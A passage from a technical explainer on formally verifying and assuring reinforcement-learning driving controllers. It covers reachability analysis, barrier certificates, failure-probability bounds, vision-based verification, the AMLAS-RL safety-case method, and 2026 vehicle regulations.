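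The shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run-time filter for a simulated highway, enforces a fixed safe distance of 20 metres. That may be enough when the other vehicles are moving, as they are in the simulation, because the distance a car needs then depends on the difference in speed. It is too short for a car at motorway speed to stop before a stationary obstacle.

ACAS Xu has the same gap between decisions and outcomes. Most of the work on it checks single outputs, for example that the network advises a turn when another aircraft is close. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the closed loop instead and found that the network was unsafe.

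### Following the car through time

Closed-loop reachability analysis extends the bounds to a whole trajectory:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can take in those states.
3. Use a model of the vehicle to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set, and the motion leading to it, contains no collision.
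5. Repeat from the new set.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 24 to 26 metres away. Its policy brakes fully at 6 m/s² when the gap is below 25 metres and otherwise holds its speed. Because only some starting states lead to braking, a simple verifier allows both actions from all of them. After a tenth of a second, its set of possible states includes a car 22.5 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 15 m/s. No car can reach that state, because one that started 24 metres away would have braked. From then on every car in the set brakes, and the verifier proves that they all stop at least 3.75 metres short. If it splits the starting set at 25 metres and analyses each part separately, it can prove a margin of 4.75 metres.

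The simple version therefore loses a metre of margin in a single step. If the engineer had required a margin of four metres, this version would have given an inconclusive result even though the policy is safe. These losses accumulate over many steps, and the predicted set can grow until it touches the obstacle.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), a controller counts as certified safe up to a given step if the over-approximated states up to that step, including those between decisions, include no unsafe states. The proof can cover all future time if the states possible after the next step all lie inside the current set, because the car can then never leave that set. But no algorithm can decide exact reachability for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, so some safe controllers will always remain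 uncertified.

Current tools can still handle only small problems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced a verifier called CLIPPER, which applies branch and bound to the network and the vehicle's motion together. They tested it on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The required property is false in four of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. The table compares CLIPPER with its closest competitor, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

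| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No verdict |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No verdict | No verdict |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No verdict | No verdict |

None of the six tools in the comparison solved the last two problems. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's slower results to the boxes it uses to enclose the possible states. The boxes are aligned with the axes, so they fit badly when a vehicle's turning rotates the true set. The proofs are for versions of the problems in which time advances in steps, so they do not cover the motion between steps.

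A failed proof can still guide a repair. For the car that brakes at 20 metres, changing the last decision before the crash would not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. It would have to start braking 52 metres away, about 22 decisions before the impact. Kresse and colleagues' method searches for that point. If no alternative action makes the failing states safe, it goes back one decision and looks for a safe continuation one step longer. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected regions, whereas retraining could alter its behaviour everywhere.

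Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and a simulated car this way. The method requires a controller that divides the states into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary PPO policy.

When engineers cannot prove that a policy always follows a rule, they can use falsification, which searches for a single trajectory that breaks it. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification needs fewer assumptions and scales better than verification, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

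### Rules with deadlines

Linear temporal logic, the language of "always" and "eventually", has no clock. A car that must eventually leave a junction may take an hour. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities. For example,

$$\square_{[0,10]}\,(\text{gap} \ge 2)$$

requires a gap of at least two metres throughout the next ten seconds. The logic also gives each trajectory a score for how clearly it meets the rule. A drive with a smallest gap of 3.1 metres scores 1.1, and one with a smallest gap of 1.5 metres scores −0.5. A search for failures can use this score to move towards worse and worse trajectories.

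To verify a rule in linear temporal logic, a tool tracks the policy, its environment and the rule's automaton together. If the model of the policy and environment has 10,000 states and the automaton has 8, there are up to 80,000 combinations. The automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the rule. Marzari and colleagues consider this approach intractable for tasks with many variables or long horizons.

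### Certificates that replace the long calculation

A barrier certificate avoids following the car step by step. It uses the same kind of function *h* as a barrier-function filter, but to check the policy before use and not to correct its actions. The function has to meet three conditions:

- *h* is zero or positive in every starting state.
- *h* is negative in every collision state.
- If *h* is zero or positive now, it is still zero or positive after the policy's next action.

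Together they imply that the car never collides, however long it drives, although the third condition covers only one step.

A natural candidate for the car that brakes at 20 metres is the braking filter's function, *h* = *g* − *v*²/12, with *g* in metres and *v* in m/s. At a gap of 52.5 metres and 25 m/s, *h* is 0.4. The policy keeps the car at that speed, the gap shrinks to 50 metres, and *h* falls to −2.1. The third condition fails, so the check detects the problem about two seconds before the crash, without simulating the motion that follows. A failed certificate does not prove that a policy is unsafe, because a different function might have worked.

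Similarly, a Lyapunov function can be used to prove stability. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases with every step. If a lane-keeping policy reduces the car's distance *y* from the lane centre by 10% per step, then *V* = *y*² falls by 19% per step, so the car settles at the lane centre. This does not prove that the car will avoid other vehicles.

For complicated systems, nobody can write a certificate function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Manganaris and colleagues give two reasons why the result may be invalid. The network may be unable to represent any valid certificate, or training may enforce the conditions only at the states it sampled. A verifier therefore has to check the conditions across the whole state space. In one common procedure, the verifier returns any state that violates the conditions, and training continues with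 that state included, repeating until the check succeeds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to set up these checks in alpha-beta-CROWN.

A learned function can improve driving even if it has not been verified. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a test on a real vehicle on a low-grip road. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state the smallest safety margin that the car will have if it reacts as well as possible. A network learned to estimate this value, and the estimate guided the policy's training. The vehicle avoided the obstacle by a larger margin and recovered from its swerve faster than under a comparison policy. Few results of this kind come from a full vehicle, but the successful test does not prove that the policy is safe, because the reachability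 margins are learned estimates.

### Limits on the probability of failure

Some methods put an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of proving that a policy never fails. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) do this for policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution, as PPO policies do during training. They group similar states into regions and use a mixed-integer program to bound the probability of each action in each region. They then calculate the highest probability of failure that these bounds allow.

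In Bacci and Parker's cruise control task, a car follows another that drives at a steady 28 m/s. The following car starts 3 to 10 metres behind at 26 to 32 m/s, and can only accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². Its policy network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. After 152 minutes of computation, Bacci and Parker could guarantee that the probability of a collision within seven decisions is at most 3.1%. With coarser regions and a shortcut that merges some of them, the computation took 29 minutes and gave an upper limit of 62%. A high limit may therefore be due more to a rough calculation than to a dangerous policy.

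The short horizon matters even more. A car that starts three metres behind at 32 m/s closes the gap at 4 m/s and needs eight metres to match the other car's speed, so it will crash after about 0.8 seconds whatever the policy does. If the starting ranges are as published, the 3.1% limit can hold only because the seven decisions end before then. The limit also covers only the randomness in the policy's own choices, since the car ahead never brakes.

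Other methods estimate how likely a single decision is to be unsafe. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues describe, combines linear relaxation with probabilistic reasoning to put an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe action within a region of inputs. It scales better than an absolute proof, but the policy can still act unsafely on the share of inputs that the bound allows.

### Mapping where a policy fails

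A verdict of "unsafe" is more useful if the engineer knows how large the unsafe region is and where it lies. Unsafe-region mapping computes all the inputs in *X* that lead to outputs in *Y*:

$$\Gamma = \{\,x \in X : f(x) \in Y\,\}$$

In the small braking network, suppose the engineer raises the upper limit of the required range of gaps from 30 to 60 metres. The brake score still exceeds the go score by 0.45 − *g*, so the policy fails to brake at every gap of 45 metres or more, which is 30% of the enlarged input set. A single counterexample would not have shown where the failures begin. At 80 km/h the car needs about 41 metres to stop, so it still has room at 45 metres, and the engineer may decide that the rule was too strict.

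An exact map takes even more work than a yes-or-no answer, because the solver cannot stop at the first failure. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Approximate methods therefore cover most of the region and leave out the rest. Marzari and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
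|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (aircraft formation) | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |

On VCAS, ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times faster than the exact method, but it missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region, so an input it leaves unmarked may still be unsafe. Engineers can still use an incomplete map to focus further training on the worst areas or to decide when a backup system should take over. To estimate risk, they also need to know how often the car enters the unsafe region, because even a tiny region may lie on a route the car drives every day.

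In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) map a policy's trajectories instead of single decisions. They start the policy from neighbouring points on a grid and measure how fast the paths separate. Sharp ridges of separation around an obstacle suggest that the policy steers away from it on both sides. Places outside the goal where many paths end may be traps where a robot would get stuck. They used this method to find serious flaws in policies that looked successful when judged by reward.

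Their theory also bounds how far paths from two nearby starting points can drift apart, if the highest rate of separation in the region is known. At a rate of 0.1 per step, a small difference can grow by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7, in 20 steps. In practice, they estimate the rate from grid points, so they could miss a sharp change between two points. The policies they examined also have only two state variables, so the maps are better suited to diagnosis than to proof.

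### Policies beyond the reach of current tools

The policies in the survey's comparison are fully connected networks that choose among a few actions. Pole balancing, for example, has four inputs, and the lunar lander has eight. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of learned policies. The 12 problems that Akinwande and colleagues used come close, but they cover neural controllers in general, and only a few involve road vehicles.

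A recurrent policy has a memory, so its action depends on what it has observed before. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van, whether the car slows down depends on whether the network's memory still represents the pedestrian, which a verifier cannot determine from the current image alone. The verifier would have to consider every memory state that a real history can produce, and nobody has a good way to describe that set. If it uses a larger set, it may report failures that depend on memories the policy could never have.

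Transformers, the networks behind language models and vision-language-action models, are difficult to verify for different reasons. They multiply quantities that depend on the input and apply a function called softmax, so their calculations, unlike a ReLU network's, can't be split into straight-line pieces. The length of their input also varies. Researchers have begun to verify small transformers, but the survey lists no such method as ready for reinforcement learning.

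The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of learning agents, and proving each agent safe separately may not prove that they are safe together. Suppose two cars on either side of an empty middle lane have each been proved to change lanes only into a free space. They can still collide if both see the same space and move into it at the same moment. Marzari and colleagues leave open under what conditions checking each agent separately is enough.

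Like a run-time filter, every closed-loop proof depends on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Engineers can allow for a range of braking strengths if they accept looser bounds, but a proof about traffic usually relies on a simplified model of how drivers behave.

### The problem of camera images

The most common objection to formal verification in driving is about the difficulty of specifying the property, not about the solver. An engineer can define "gap under 20 metres" for a policy that takes distances as input. If the policy takes images instead, the corresponding rule is "brake if the image shows an obstacle close ahead", but nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show an obstacle. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore treats closed-loop verification of vision-based systems as a separate line of research from verification of small controllers, which are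 relatively easy to verify.

Many studies sidestep the problem by allowing every pixel of an image to change by a small amount. This tests sensitivity to noise but doesn't represent a change in the weather. A limit loose enough to turn day into night also allows countless images that no camera could take.

One approach is to verify only the part of the system that comes after perception. Engineers assume that the perception software reports distances correctly to within, say, one metre, and prove that the controller is safe under that assumption. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but only testing can support the assumption.

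Another approach is to replace the camera with a mathematical model. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses geometric transformations, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) applies reachability analysis to learned models of what a system will observe. The proof then holds only for images that the model can produce, so somebody still has to show that real images are among them.

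The most ambitious recent attempt in driving describes a change of weather with a single number. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, rendered each point of a CARLA road twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every mixture of the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{cond}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

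The verifier has to bound the steering angle over one unknown, *s*, rather than thousands of independent pixels. It could therefore analyse networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs in a few minutes per case. An earlier attempt to model fog with a physical formula had failed because the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

The networks steered at a constant 32 km/h and had learned by imitation, not by reinforcement. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that a steering error of about 0.8 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, would use up the free space in the lane. They counted a policy as certified if the change in steering due to the weather, averaged along the route, could not exceed that tolerance for any choice of *s* at each point. They then compared the verdicts with actual laps in the simulator:

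| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear conditions only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial road, clear conditions only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
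| Arterial road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The verification result matched the simulated drive in 10 of 12 cases, and no certified policy left its lane. In the other two, the steering exceeded the tolerance only if the strength of the fog or darkness varied from point to point in the worst possible pattern, which no simulator lap could reproduce.

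The agreement is less impressive on closer inspection. The 1.85 seconds came from the highway laps, so the highway verdicts are not fully independent, although a fairly wide range of values would have produced the same verdicts. On the arterial road, the policy trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full fog and in full low sun, yet the calculated steering changes were only 69% and 37% of the tolerance, respectively. The policy failed certification because the changes reached 101% and 187% at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues see this as a failure hidden between the test cases. But nobody drove at those intermediate strengths, and at full strength, where the car left its lane, the calculation alone would have predicted a safe lap.

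Averaging along the route also weakens the guarantee. The calculation used 133 points on the arterial road, spaced about 1.6 seconds of driving apart. If the weather changed the steering by twice the tolerance at two neighbouring points and not at all elsewhere, the average change would be 3% of the tolerance. The policy would be certified even though the car could leave its lane there.

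## Building a safety case for a learned controller

A safety case is a structured argument that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines different pieces of evidence, such as a proof about how a policy steers and tests of the car's brakes and cameras, because each covers only part of the system.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car does not hit stationary vehicles in its lane". Evidence is material that supports a claim, such as test results, a proof or maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. Most claims are too broad to support directly, so engineers divide them into narrower ones until each has its own evidence.

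The claims apply only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. These include the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A narrow domain makes a claim easier to support, but the manufacturer then has to show that the car can detect when it is about to leave it.

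### A claim about the stopped van

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will hit a stationary vehicle in its lane at most once in 800,000 km. The operational design domain is dry city streets with a limit of 50 km/h. The car has a learned policy and a braking filter, and both use the same detection software. If the car comes up behind a stationary vehicle once every 1,000 km, it may fail in at most one encounter in 800. (These figures are invented too.)

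At 50 km/h, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². It travels another 1.4 metres before the filter's next decision, and the measured gap may be a metre too long. These distances add up to 18.5 metres, so the manufacturer requires detection at 20 metres or more.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the vehicle at 20 metres or more and overstates the gap by at most one metre | Test: thousands of approaches to different stopped vehicles | Whether the tests resemble the streets where the car will drive |
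| With such a reading, the filter brakes in time whatever the policy proposes | Proof: the stopping-distance calculation | Whether the installed software matches the formula, and whether the van might roll backwards |
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Test: measurements on a track | Worn tyres, or oil on the road |
| The car does not drive on wet roads | Test: trials of the rain sensor and the procedure for stopping | A sudden shower, or a road still wet after rain |
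| The policy does not need flashing hazard lights to recognise a van | Explanation: the policy still brakes when engineers switch the lights off in simulation | Other cues that nobody has thought to test |

The proof is the strongest evidence in the table, but it does not reduce the detection testing required. If the manufacturer reserves half of the permitted failures for missed detections, the software can miss at most one vehicle in 1,600. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the software has to detect about 4,800 vehicles in a row, in independent approaches.

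A safety case can greatly understate the risk of a collision if it assumes that the policy and the safety filter fail independently. Suppose the policy brakes too late on one approach in 100, and the filter also fails on one in 100. Under that assumption, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 10,000 approaches. But if the same missed detection causes both failures, they happen together, and the car collides on one approach in 100.

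The claim about hazard lights supports the main claim only indirectly. If the other four claims hold, the filter stops the car even when the policy ignores the van, so the explanation mainly helps avoid unnecessary emergency braking. It would matter far more in a car without a filter.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method for building safety arguments about machine learning components. Researchers at the University of York developed it with supervised learning in mind. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages.

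| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on the system, its task and its surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
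| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, a log of design choices that includes the reward function, and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the policy inside the complete system, and a log of its errors |

At every stage, the team fills in an argument template with the evidence it has collected. If a requirement fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

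The largest change is in stage 3. Because a reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, the team has no finished data set to inspect and must plan the training process instead. The original method has four criteria for data, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator. Its sensor readings must match those of the deployed system (relevance), and its physics must be right (accuracy). The simulator must cover the whole operating environment (completeness), and training must return to important situations often enough (balance).

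Stage 2 also changes. It is hard to say which individual actions are safe, so the requirements mostly concern sequences of actions, such as a whole trip. In stage 5, a separate team looks for situations in which the policy fails, and the developers are not allowed to see the team's plan while they build the policy.

### What happened to the small delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle has 250 time steps to reach a goal before its energy runs out, and it must avoid an obstacle and eight zones that might damage the goods. The vehicle, goal, obstacle and zones all start in random positions. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. It learned with deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic algorithm.

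The developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. The team also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 more trials and used a program called PRISM to calculate the model's success and collision rates.

| Requirement | Developers' trials | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
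|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal on at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy appeared to meet all three requirements until it started near the obstacle, where it failed the first two. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to stage 3, and the vehicle never reached deployment. The demonstration shows that a separate team can use a few well-chosen tests to find a weakness that 1,000 random trials missed.

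Some of the verdicts are uncertain. With random starts, the policy succeeded in 60.2% of 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so it may not have met the first requirement even under those conditions. The interval for starts near the obstacle is 51% to 64%, so the failure there is not certain either.

The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the teams checked only the average, which can stay under 20 even if some missions far exceed it. The developers had recorded the time for each trial, so they could have counted the missions that exceeded the limit.

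The demonstration also leaves out the transfer to a real vehicle, because Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator represents their vehicle perfectly. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They also describe an earlier safety case for the reinforcement learning component of a small real car made by Quanser. Its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, and did so after they had built the component. Neither project took a learned controller through every stage and into use.

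### What the industry standards require

The main functional safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A learned policy, however, can cause a crash without any malfunction. Three newer documents address this risk more directly.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, the software may fail to recognise a van lying on its side even when the camera image is clear. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low.

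ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers safety requirements, data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. ISO can issue this type of document before a full standard is ready.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate. Manufacturers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show after release that a claim in the case is false.

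None of the three requires a formal proof about a neural network or a particular method of explaining one, though a manufacturer may use either as evidence. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible and monitor their vehicles on the road, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The vehicles must also record safety-related data. The draft regulation used a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

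The safety case is central to these rules. The draft requires the manufacturer to use it to argue that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley, the draft set general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it set no numerical thresholds and did not require any particular technology. The drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

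Much will depend on how authorities interpret such general wording. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the accompanying guidance on evidence was still a draft, awaiting revision for a September meeting. Basic definitions are still under discussion, including whether animals count as road users. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

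The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says it should take effect in January 2027. That date fits the six-month objection period in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), whereas UN News gives "roughly one month". Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with other systems, including the United States, and changes national law only if a country adopts it through its own procedures.

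In the European Union, UN regulations become part of vehicle approval law, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. Since 2022, the EU has also had its own rules for approving automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), which combine audits, tests and a review of the safety documentation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle approval law.

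In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety principles on the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The United States still has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, a safety case is hard to turn into a federal standard. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, instead plans to define driving skills that a vehicle must have and assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's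 head wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for such standards. In June 2026, the agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, even though they do not meet some existing standards. NHTSA can issue and update Zoox's operating permissions as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

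Fixed tests are easier for an outsider to check than a long argument. However, a company could train its policy on the published test scenes, and the policy might pass every test but fail on slightly different roads. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping the pass mark fixed and varying the positions, speeds and lighting without notice.

These UN, EU, UK and US rules cover how the vehicle performs and how the manufacturer manages risk. None of them requires formal proof or an explanation of the network's reasoning before a learned driving policy goes on the road. The data recorder in the UN rules helps investigators reconstruct a crash, but a record of speeds and commands does not show why the network issued those commands. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that regulators do not need access to all the software if manufacturers prove that a car recognises unfamiliar situations,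 takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. These abilities would be easier to test than a network's reasoning, but a car that misreads a situation may not recognise it as unfamiliar.

### When a safety case confirms itself

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made this argument for years, and recommends that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

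In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A robotaxi company could similarly assume that its cars are safe because they have driven millions of miles without a crash.

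AMLAS-RL's small demonstration shows how easily errors can enter the documents. The printed reward function adds ten points for hitting the obstacle. Two of the formulas for the probability model have swapped labels, so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and allow the vehicle to reach its goal on at most 10%. The results suggest that the software used the correct versions, but a reviewer who checked only that a reward function and formulas were present would have missed both errors.

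Defenders of safety cases reply that these are faults of badly made cases, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. One remedy is to have people who did not build the system search for failures, as AMLAS-RL does. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend another, which is to record every serious reason a claim might be false and treat the case as unfinished until somebody has answered each one. In the van example, a reviewer might object that the detection tests included no vehicles lying on their sides. The manufacturer would then have to test detection of such vehicles or narrow its claim.

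These remedies work only if reviewers have enough time, expertise and independence to reject a safety case. This is hard to ensure when the manufacturer pays the reviewers and decides which data they see. Government audits can help, but auditors need to understand learned policies well enough to notice violations that are not visible in average results.

Monitoring after release depends less on the reviewers' judgement. Waymo could count illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses and set a limit in advance. If the rate stayed above that limit after a software change, the claim that the change had solved the problem would be false, even if no car had hit a child. This works only for hazards the company already knows about, because it has to decide what to count.
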